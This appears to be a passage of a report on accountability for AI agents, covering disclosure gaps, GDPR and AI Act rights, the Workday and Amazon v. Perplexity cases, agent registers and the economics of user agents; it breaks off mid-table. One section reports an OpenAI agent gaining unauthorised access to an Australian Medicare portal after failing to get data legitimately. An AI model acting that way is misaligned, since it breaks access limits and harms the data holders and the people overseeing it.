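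The difficult step varies from case to case. A patient who gets a refusal letter knows the deployer, because the insurer's name is on the letter, but may not know that an agent wrote it. This matters because some legal rights apply only to automated decisions. Also, if the agent's instructions were faulty, they probably affected other patients too, and the patients could complain together. Someone who sees posts about insurance rules from an invented nurse may get no further than the first step. Someone who sells a used bike through a weak agent has no reason to start, because they don't notice the loss.

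Even people who know what happened may give up if they need years-old payslips to prove it, as under Robodebt, or if an appeal would recover only £20. A deployer that takes a little from each of many people will therefore face few complaints.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes the public information available at the end of 2025 on 30 widely used general-purpose agents. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally leave this disclosure to the business. A health insurer using such a platform, for example, would decide whether to tell its patients, and it may prefer not to.

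Websites also have trouble recognising agents. Only seven of the 30 publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can check. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from.

Information about safety is just as patchy. The index has eight safety fields for each agent, or 240 in total, and 135 of them are empty. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight. The researchers found nothing about outside testing for 23 agents. They searched public documents and did not test the agents themselves, so an empty field does not prove that a safeguard is missing. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four developers made substantive comments.

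Better disclosure by developers would still leave out much of what deployers do. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. But a patient never interacts with an agent that only reads the claim file and recommends refusing the claim. Public bodies are sometimes required to report their use of AI, but they don't always comply. *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) describes research that found many Australian federal agencies were failing to report properly.

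### The agent on the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how long even a government can take to learn that an agent has acted. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medical care. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files there.

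Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the access to 19 June, using documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing what its models had done in training, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The documents show that its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, Australian time. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 30 days after the discovery and 83 days after the access.

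It emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked the inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email. The government made the incident public on 24 September.

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI also said it had not intended the agent's actions, and the agent was not deciding anyone's claim. The case is therefore evidence about detection and notice, but has little bearing on whether people can get reasons or compensation.

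Services Australia's security centre operates around the clock, but it did not notice the access. A patient or a small clinic would have much less chance of noticing it. The government depended on OpenAI to find and report the incident, and both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that reporting was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

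The delay was not technically necessary. OpenAI later began monitoring its models in real time during testing. According to Infobae, the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours.

The Australian government had considerable influence once it knew. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, and Kwon told a parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough. On 10 November the government accepted all the recommendations of an urgent review. It plans to make companies report such incidents, set up an AI regulator that can impose significant penalties, and consider changes to criminal law. The legislation should reach Parliament in 2027. A patient who learned that an agent had read a private file could not call an executive to a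 hearing or propose a new law.

### Rights in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person still has the right to obtain human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

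Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an insurer could try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal that its agents propose. European data protection authorities say that the employee must have real influence over the result, so a token approval does not count. But a patient can hardly tell from the refusal letter whether the employee reviewed the file or simply approved the refusal.

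In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a low score to someone whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. Had the court agreed, the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no decision to explain. By the same reasoning, a company that supplies an agent's recommendations to an insurer may have duties of its own towards a patient. Courts would have to settle case by case how strongly the insurer must rely on the recommendations for those duties to apply.

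In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result could help. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

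An agent built on a language model has no such formula, but the insurer could run the agent again on the same file with one change, such as adding a missing hospital record. The agent may answer differently from one run to the next, so the insurer would have to repeat the test many times. If the agent refused the claim in 90 of 100 runs without the record and in 5 of 100 with it, the patient would know to send the record.

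Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has significant adverse effects, even if a human makes the final decision. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, and pricing for health insurance. It does not clearly include a private insurer's decisions on claims, so the patient may have no right under Article 86 to learn why the insurer refused to pay for an operation.

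The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties include telling people that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case and keeping the system's logs. Without these duties, people may not know to ask about the system's role in the decision, and a deployer may lack the records it needs to answer.

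These rights offer little protection against some practices in markets and politics. A driver who overpays by 3 cents per litre has not received a decision with a significant personal effect, and neither has someone persuaded by a swarm of fake accounts. The GDPR's rights also belong to individuals, so a clinic run as a company cannot invoke them against an insurer's negotiating agent.

### Rights in the United States

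The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, and people often have to rely on older laws, such as those against discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening software and had been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

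Workday argued that it was not responsible because the employers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was legally the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over nationwide. Workday denies that its software discriminated, and neither ruling decided whether it did.

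The rulings help people at two of the five steps. Applicants can sue one supplier instead of 100 employers, and they can share the cost of finding out how the software works. But Mobley came to suspect automation only from the timing of an email, and he waited more than two years for permission to bring other applicants into the case.

California adopted a law in 2026 on firing decisions that employers leave to AI alone. Being fired has a large effect on one person, who at least knows who deployed the AI. As with Article 22, the law's effect will depend largely on how much a manager has to do before a decision no longer counts as the AI's alone. Other rules are needed to protect rejected applicants and workers who get fewer hours under an agent-written schedule.

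### Harm without a decision to appeal

All of these rights assume that a particular decision harmed a particular person, but some effects of agents don't come from any single decision. If every bank, landlord and insurer in a town replaces its telephone staff with agents, people may no longer be able to explain an unusual problem to a human, even though each company made a sensible choice and no agent made a mistake.

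*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, helps organisations govern agents that deal with one another. It separates agents that one organisation controls, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, where nobody has overall control. For each risk, it identifies who can act. It explicitly leaves out "diffuse societal impacts", the combined effects of widespread adoption that nobody can trace to one failure.

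This is a reasonable limit for a technical framework, and Reid and colleagues say the omitted effects are important and need further work. They also explain why companies are unlikely to address these effects voluntarily. Harms such as people losing control over their own lives are not financial, so companies give them little weight when assessing risks, while agents' speed and efficiency give companies a reason to keep replacing people. An insurer could follow the whole framework and still add to the problem. Individual appeals cannot address this kind of harm. A legislature or regulator would have to act, for instance by requiring banks to keep some staff whom customers can reach.

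### Agent identifiers and registers

When a particular agent causes harm, an identifier could link its actions to a responsible person or company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this "thin" identification and compare it to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. They imagine someone who lets an agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, federal investigators arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one approved the change or who was responsible for it.

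Identifiers could work with a register of deployers. An insurer would register its fleet of agents, and each agent would attach a signed number to its letters and web requests. A patient or clinic could look up the number to find the insurer's name, the agent's purpose and an address for complaints. Identifiers that lead back to the deployer would also reveal when one deployer is using many agents to pose as different people. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person.

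The technical standards for such identifiers largely exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues the identifiers themselves. Reid and colleagues would like an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, a free service that made secure connections standard on the web by issuing certificates automatically. They suggest that a standards body could organise this with government funding. Agent platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but people who run agents on their own computers have nobody comparable to issue them. Cancelling an identifier is also hard when nobody knows everyone who might rely on it.

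Arbel and colleagues go further and propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. An AI system would need the company's digital certificate to sign a contract or spend the company's money, so every such action could be traced to the owners. Victims could sue the company and claim its assets. But as with any limited company, the owners might leave too little money in it to compensate victims, unless the law required insurance or a minimum amount of capital.

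Identifiers can also reduce people's privacy. If a personal agent gave its user's name on every website, a landlord would know which tenants were looking for another flat, and a debt adviser or clinic would know who had asked for help. Companies could combine records of these visits into a detailed profile of the user.

An agent's identifier could instead work like a car's number plate, with only a court or regulator able to look up the owner. But the register could leak or a government could misuse it, and websites could still follow the same number from visit to visit. Giving each website a different number would prevent this tracking, but would make it harder to notice that one person was running 2,000 agents.

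The people affected mainly need to know which organisations are acting on them, and organisations have a weaker claim to privacy than individuals. A register could therefore name companies and public bodies that run large fleets of agents but let individuals use pseudonyms. Some companies might hide a fleet behind many individual accounts, so whoever issues the pseudonyms would need to check privately that each account belongs to a different person. Even a perfect register would only help people find the deployer. They would still need a reason for the decision, someone with the authority to change it, and a remedy.

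### Why a say might matter

The all-affected principle in democratic theory holds that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. On this view, patients have a claim to influence how the insurer uses agents simply because the agents affect them. The principle offers one reply to a deployer who objects that people need good treatment but don't need a say.

The principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them goes too far if taken literally. In an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a woman's choice of husband deeply affects all four of her suitors, but the three she turns down have no right to vote on it. Robert Goodin has pointed out that almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so a strict version of the principle would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. One response is to make people's influence proportional to their stake, so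 that a patient waiting for an operation would have a much stronger claim than a driver who overpays by 3 cents a litre. People can also have a say without having a vote, for example by being able to object and get an answer.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to answer for it. On this account of freedom, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an unwelcome order, because the master could start tomorrow and the slave has to stay on good terms with him.

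Even if the insurer's agents pay every valid claim quickly, Pettit would say that the insurer already dominates patients if it could order the agents to delay all expensive claims and patients had no alternative and no effective appeal. Prompt payment depends on the insurer's wishes, which may change with a new owner. To delay claims with human staff, the insurer would have to retrain hundreds of people, but agents need only a new instruction. Pettit's remedy is to give people control over the power they are subject to, partly by letting them contest how others use it.

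Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the insurer is very unlikely to delay claims, its patients lose very little freedom. A supporter of Pettit can answer that patients have no way to know how likely delays are, and that they may already avoid complaining to keep the insurer's goodwill. Both sides would have reason to support cheap appeals and independent inspections, which make abuse less likely and give patients some control.

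Different people have a claim to a say under the all-affected principle than under Pettit's account of domination. Pricing software affects drivers who overpay slightly but hardly dominates them, since the most it can do is charge them a bit more. Patients of the generous insurer may be dominated even though they have lost nothing. Their claim to a say does not depend on proving a loss, which is useful when losses are hard to detect.

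### Did people have a say before?

One objection is that companies didn't ask customers' permission to hire staff or buy software either. Patients never voted on their insurer's claims manager or its old database, but they had an indirect say because they could choose another insurer and because the governments they elected regulated the industry. On this view, the same indirect say is enough when companies use agents.

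The objection is correct that agents have not taken away a direct say that people used to have. Giving customers a vote on every new tool would also be unworkable. But the objection depends on competition and regulation working well, and agents can make both less effective.

Competition pushes a company to treat customers well only if they can notice bad treatment and leave. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents apparently did not notice. Competition does nothing for benefits claimants and little for rejected job applicants. It works better for goods that people buy often and can compare, so a shop that uses an agent to answer questions about shoes probably needs no new form of accountability.

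Regulators need to know what companies are doing, but much of this is not public. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none, and the estimated share for the 1,000 largest was 62%. Almost no companies mentioned the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, although a panel of experts had rated it among the most severe risks. A company can manage a risk without writing about it, and the sample excludes several leading AI developers because they are not listed. Still, regulators who rely on public documents would learn very little about the risk of concentrated power.

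Compulsory reporting can change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British companies required to publish their greenhouse gas emissions cut them by about 8% compared with similar European companies. Australia's response to the Medicare incident also supports the objection up to a point. Its elected government had a plan for a regulator less than seven weeks after the disclosure, though it could start only after OpenAI had decided to tell it about the incident.

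Staff used to provide another check. A claims handler could warn a patient, refuse an unfair instruction or talk to a journalist, and a company that replaces its staff with agents loses most of the people who might do so. However, a court could order an insurer to rerun its agents on 10,000 old claims and compare the results. This would help patients only if the law required the insurer to keep the records and gave someone outside the company the right to see them.

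The case for a more direct say is strongest where people cannot leave, a decision can seriously harm them, and outsiders cannot see how the deployer reached it. Disability benefits meet all three conditions, as does health insurance for someone no other insurer will accept. Elections every few years are too slow to help a claimant whose rent is due on Friday, but a quick appeal to an official who can restart the payment might help in time.

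## Agents that work for the people affected

People could use agents to quickly appeal a denied claim, check a hospital bill, look for a cheaper insurer or keep phoning until somebody answers. Large organisations already have staff for such work, so cheap agents could help individuals more than the organisations they deal with.

### Cheaper searching, complaining and switching

Economists use "transaction costs" to mean the effort of using a market, such as finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI agents could do much of this work at very low cost. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that transaction costs are central to how people organise companies and markets.

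Suppose the patient would need 15 hours to compare all 60 health policies on sale, at 15 minutes each. If the patient values an hour at £12, that time is worth £180, which is more than the £100 a year that a better policy might save. If an agent finds that policy for £2, the patient gains £98 in the first year. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to accept similar or even slightly worse decisions if agents save them enough effort. In this example, an agent that found a saving of only £80 would still be worth using.

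Agents could also reduce differences in experience. Most people buy a home about once a decade, often from someone whose professional agent sells homes every week. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could draw on millions of transactions to give an occasional buyer the bargaining power of a frequent one.

To work for the people affected, agents must be capable, know what their users want and act faithfully. Knowing what users want is easier in some markets than in others. Someone selling a home mostly cares about the price and how quickly it sells, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from schools to commuting time. Choosing health insurance also involves many preferences, and an agent that misunderstands how much a patient values one hospital may pick the wrong policy. Searching also helps only if the user has other options, so a patient whom no other insurer will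 accept gains nothing from it.

Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents could overload markets with requests and lead sellers to make prices harder to compare. They consider the overall effect on people's welfare an open question. One of the five researchers works for Amazon, which has a large stake in how shopping agents develop, though the chapter gives only the researchers' own views.

Séb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to conflicts in which one party's activity bothers many others. Suppose night deliveries would save a supermarket £10,000 a year but disturb 400 households, each of which would accept them for £15 a year. Paying every household would cost £6,000 a year and leave the supermarket £4,000 better off. But if reaching an agreement took £30 of staff time per household, the talks would cost £12,000, so nobody would start them. At 50p per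 household, the talks would cost £200.

This bargain needs a law settling whether the supermarket must pay to make noise or the households must pay for quiet. It also needs enforceable agreements and honest answers, since one household could demand £2,000 if the deal required everyone's consent. Even if these conditions are met, a poor household may accept £15 because it needs the money, not because the noise bothers it less.

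### Platform agents and user agents

Easier searching helps a patient only if the agent works for the patient. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar contrast platform agents with "agent advocates", which users control. An agent advocate has a duty to act for the person who authorised it, including when it deals with platforms and public offices. A platform agent may recommend the insurance policy with the highest commission, but an agent advocate that did so would breach its duty to the patient.

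An agent does not necessarily work for its user just because its provider is independent of the shop. Muse, Meta's new personal agent, can search the web, negotiate, buy things and make phone calls, according to The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies*. It is free to use, so Meta will presumably have to earn money from it another way. Perplexity presents itself as a defender of users' right to choose their own AI, but users of its web browser, Comet, have sued it, alleging that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history, according to Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*. Such addresses can contain search terms or account numbers. No court has ruled on the allegation.

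*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes three principles for deciding when platforms should let user agents in. Kolt, Lazar and an employee of the AI company Imbue are among the co-authors.

Under the principle of delegation, anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an authorised agent to use it for them. The agent only exercises its user's existing right. One objection is that a newspaper may forbid subscribers to lend their passwords to friends. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend might otherwise have bought a subscription, whereas an AI agent would never be a customer. However, the agent's provider may benefit, for example by learning what millions of people buy. Under their principle, an agent that collected training data for its provider while shopping would exceed its user's authority.

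Platforms should disclose which agents they block or slow down, and why, and agents should identify themselves and the people they act for. But if people can visit a website anonymously, their agents should by default be able to show that someone has authorised them without saying who.

Proportional restriction means a platform may limit agents only to address concrete risks. The limit must suit its purpose, no milder measure may achieve the same result, and the limit must not do more harm than good. For example, an overloaded website could cap the number of pages an agent opens per minute instead of banning all agents. Preventing fraud and protecting other people's privacy are good reasons for a restriction, but keeping customers locked in is not. Pattison and colleagues doubt that lost advertising income is a good enough reason, because the law lets people use ad blockers.

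### Amazon against Perplexity

The main legal test of these ideas so far concerns Comet's optional AI assistant, which can shop on Amazon from a customer's own account. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back the next instructions. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that it would not allow this, and objected again afterwards. Perplexity decided not to have the assistant identify itself to websites. Identification would have let Amazon block it.

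Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against Power Ventures, a company that had collected people's social media contacts in one place. The court held that a platform may withdraw a company's access even if users have shared their login details with it, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In March 2026 a district judge found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and ordered it to stop. Appeals judges suspended the order while they considered the case.

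On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers and that Perplexity probably had not, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly and the assistant was a tool, not a person who could break the law. Smith added that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

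The court did not decide whether a user's permission is enough. It found that Perplexity probably did not access Amazon's computers, so it did not have to decide whose permission Perplexity needed. It also limited its decision to the evidence in the case and left open whether a company with more control over its assistant might count as accessing the platform.

According to the opinion, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which may shift the risk to customers. Amazon could close the accounts of people who send agents, and most customers would probably stop using the agent rather than lose the account.

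In August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then amended its complaint, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

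At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one of Amazon's claims, about Perplexity's employees tinkering with the tool, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge has since dismissed part of the amended complaint but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on 1 December). Perplexity can therefore keep offering the assistant for now, but there is no final ruling that it may do so against Amazon's wishes.

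### Why companies keep agents out

Amazon started blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove the store from the app. Constantin reports that Amazon objects because Muse doesn't identify itself and apparently stores customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

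Other companies have also restricted agents. Steve Dempsey writes in an opinion piece for The Journal, an Irish news site, that Delta Air Lines has stopped agents from booking flights and that JPMorgan Chase plans to keep outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts. Citi and Bank of America have followed JPMorgan's example. Yelp, a review site for local businesses, admits only agents whose providers pay for its data.

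Banks have the best case for being careful, because someone who tricks an agent with access to an account could empty the account. It is also unclear who would have to pay for the loss. The customer, the bank and the agent's provider could each blame another, and the Ninth Circuit explicitly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions under other laws. A bank that expects to refund the customer has good reason to block agents until liability is clear. But it could instead, for example, let agents read balances and compare savings accounts while requiring the customer to approve every payment.

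The argument about traffic is weaker. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request may cause 20 times as much web traffic as a person. But by one estimate, based on websites that use the internet company Cloudflare, programs that collect training data for AI models produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users at their peak in 2025. A website could block these programs and still admit agents acting for users, if it could tell the two apart.

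Amazon gave the Ninth Circuit little evidence of harm. Its witnesses said the assistant "may not" choose the best price or delivery method. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping outside agents out of its store, because it launched its own agents in 2025 and sells advertising there. Perplexity said Amazon wanted to block Comet because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see these ads, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalised recommendations and so show people products that don't fit their shopping history, though some customers may want that.

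Platforms with a commercial interest in blocking user agents can do so more easily when the agents identify themselves, so providers have little reason to be open about their agents unless platforms have a duty to let them in. Without such a duty, access depends on private deals. Dempsey reports that Meta has agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy that let its assistant shop with them. A small provider would find it hard to get such agreements, so its users' agents could search only part of the market.

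### The AI AGENT Act

On 29 June 2026, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published a discussion draft of a law that would create a duty to admit agents. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes it as the first draft federal law on the power of AI agents.

The draft covers online platforms with at least 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. It would require them to offer, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, an interface through which agents chosen by their users could shop, select content or change account settings. Goodman compares this with a 1968 decision by the US communications regulator that required telephone companies to let customers connect their own equipment.

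The draft also imposes a duty of loyalty. An agent must not benefit itself at its user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It must protect the user's data, keep records that the user can see, and get permission before passing work to another agent. These duties would apply to platforms' own agents too, so Amazon's assistant Alexa would have to act in the customer's interest when shopping on Amazon. Providers would register their agents with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Independent organisations could certify agents, and courts would presume that a certified agent had met its duties unless someone proved otherwise.

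That presumption is only as reliable as the certification. Goodman considers keeping agents faithful, and verifying that they remain so, a very hard technical problem. If an agent recommends the second-best policy, the cause may be a commission, a misunderstanding or an ordinary mistake, and a certifier cannot tell which from one recommendation. The certifier could instead send the agent 1,000 similar test customers, randomly vary which insurer pays the commission, and check whether the agent recommends that insurer more often.

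The threshold would also exclude many of the organisations that matter most to the people affected. An insurer with 5 million customers would have no duty to admit the patient's agent, and neither would most landlords or employers. The draft is mainly about online commerce, so it offers little to someone who wants an agent to deal with a benefits office. It may be hard to enforce even against the companies it covers, since the EU has struggled to enforce similar access rules against Apple and Meta. People who cannot afford a good agent would also gain little from the right to bring one.

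### A basic agent for everyone

Sharp and colleagues discuss universal basic agency, which would entitle everyone to an agent of adequate quality. According to Pattison and colleagues, Krier suggests a similar idea, baseline services. A government could provide a public agent or give people money to buy one.

A public agent would not need commissions or advertising, and one organisation could test it thoroughly. But a patient refused benefits by a government would have to rely on a government's agent to appeal. Public defenders face a similar conflict in criminal trials, and are usually paid from public funds with protections for their independence. A public agent would need the same protection. Claimants would also share any error in the agent, and might all miss the same ground for appeal.

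A subsidy would let people choose among competing agents and stop using any that served them badly. But people often cannot tell how well an agent bargains, so providers might collect the subsidy and still take commissions from sellers. The government could limit the subsidy to agents that pass independent tests and accept no money from the parties they bargain with. Ten complex tasks a month for each of 50 million adults would cost $7.2 billion a year at EY's estimate of $1.20 per task. Paying only for benefit claims and appeals would cost far less.

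It is also hard to say how good a patient's agent needs to be. An agent that reads a policy correctly and files an appeal on time is useful whatever agent the insurer uses. But Project Deal suggests that in a negotiation the patient's agent has to compare well with the insurer's, and the insurer can always buy a better one. Pattison and colleagues mention credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but an insurer with the stronger agent has little reason to accept that limit.

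### When both sides buy agents

Even equal agents can leave both sides worse off when they fight over a fixed sum. Suppose the insurer and the patient dispute £1,000. If neither or both use an agent, they split it evenly. If only one does, that side gets £750. An agent costs £100. After paying for their agents, they keep:

| Who buys an agent | Insurer | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | £500 | £500 |
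| Only the insurer | £650 | £250 |
| Only the patient | £250 | £650 |
| Both | £400 | £400 |

Each side does better with an agent, whatever the other does, so both buy one. The split stays even, and each ends up £100 poorer than if neither had bought one. The £200 goes to the agents' suppliers.

If the insurer already has an agent, the patient still gains by using one, ending up with £400 instead of £250. A free agent from the government would leave the patient with £500, but taxpayers would pay the agent's £100 cost. Everyone would spend less if neither side used an agent, and some small-claims courts keep costs down in a similar way by not letting lawyers represent the parties. A ban on agents would be hard to enforce, because an insurer could secretly use them to prepare its case.

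Cheaper agents may not reduce the waste, because both sides can buy more of them. In a standard economic model of contests, a side that spends x against an opponent's y wins a share x/(x + y) of the disputed sum V. Its net gain is

V × x/(x + y) − x.

A side gains from spending an extra pound as long as V × y/(x + y)² is greater than 1, where V is the sum in dispute, x is that side's spending and y is its opponent's. Two equal opponents therefore spend V/4 each, or £250 each on a £1,000 dispute, which adds up to half the sum in dispute. If the price of agents halves, each side buys twice as many and spends the same amount.

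Real disputes probably waste less, because the hundredth draft of a letter is little better than the tenth. If the winning share depends on x and y raised to the power 0.2, which makes returns fall faster, each side spends only £50. Together they waste a tenth of the disputed sum and still split it evenly.

### Where user agents create value

Many dealings between people and companies can produce a net gain. A patient who finds a policy that covers the right hospital benefits without anyone else having to lose as much, and a negotiation over several issues can benefit both sides. Suppose a clinic would give up £300 to get paid within ten days, and paying that quickly costs the insurer £50. Agents that discover this can agree on faster payment at a lower price and share a gain of £250. On a small contract, staff might never ask about payment timing.

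User agents can also make decisions more accurate. If an insurer refused a valid claim because of a missing record, the patient's agent can supply the record, and the insurer then pays what it owes under the policy. This takes money from the insurer, but the patient had already paid premiums for that coverage.

If agents make it easier to appeal, some appeals could become unnecessary. Suppose that wrongly refusing a £100 claim saves the insurer £100 if the patient gives up, while an appeal always succeeds and costs the insurer £60 to handle. If 5% of patients appeal, each wrongful refusal saves the insurer £92 on average. If agents raise the share to 70%, each one costs the insurer £12 on average. Once more than 62.5% of patients appeal, a profit-seeking insurer would do better to pay valid claims at once. But it could also respond by making appeals harder, as some overloaded public offices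 have done.

Agents could also help people act together. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could identify shared grievances and coordinate complaints or a move to another supplier. If an insurer wrongly deducts £20 from each of 20,000 patients, hardly any will sue, but their agents could find the pattern and bring a joint claim for £400,000. To do this, the agents would have to share information about their users' cases, with the users' consent and without medical details.

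### One supplier for both sides

These benefits are less certain if one company supplies both the patient's agent and the insurer's. This may well be common, since most widely used agents run on models from three companies.

In the £1,000 dispute, the supplier earns £200 if both sides buy agents and nothing if neither does, so it gains from a contest that leaves its customers worse off. A supplier with no competitors could charge each side up to £250, because a side without an agent gets £250 instead of £500 when its opponent has one. The supplier could then collect half the disputed sum. Competition between suppliers would push the price towards the cost of running an agent, but it would not remove each side's reason to buy one.

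The insurer is also a more valuable customer than the patient, so a supplier could give the insurer's agent better tools or more computing time. Even without favouritism, an insurer that knows which model the patient uses could practise negotiating with copies of it to learn which offers it tends to accept. A patient could try the same, but has only one negotiation in which to use the results. Liang and Xu found that two copies of one model do not always split a surplus evenly.

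Law firms generally may not represent both sides of a lawsuit. A similar ban for AI models would be hard to apply because there are so few leading suppliers, and a patient might have to give up the best agent whenever the insurer used the same company. Rules could instead require the supplier to keep the two sides' data apart, tell both of them about the conflict, and offer them the same model on the same terms. An outside tester could run the same disputes repeatedly, swapping the roles of the two customers' agents, to check whether the insurer's agent wins more often.

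## Whether early advantages become lasting concentrations of power

A patient's agent may win an appeal against an insurer this year and lose the next one because the insurer has since bought better agents. A modest early lead could become permanent if organisations can use their gains from agents to get further ahead, but it fades within a few years if rivals and customers catch up.

### How a lead could feed itself

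Suppose insurer A's fleet of AI agents can do twice as much work as insurer B's. A bargains harder with clinics and handles claims more cheaply, so it can lower its premiums and win customers from B. The new customers bring revenue and records, such as which claim refusals patients challenged. A spends the revenue on more and better agents and trains them on the records. As it grows, A can also pay for more lobbyists, and ministers have more reason to listen to it if it insures a third of voters.

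The lead can shrink at any of these steps. Customers may not switch for a slightly lower premium, the extra agents may add little, or B may buy equally good agents a year later for half the price.

In a simple model, everything depends on how strong the links are together. Let r be A's lead over B, so r = 2 means that A's fleet can do twice as much. In each round of the loop the lead r becomes r^a, and after n rounds the original lead has become

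r^(aⁿ).

A lead of 2 to 1 then develops as follows:

| Exponent a | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
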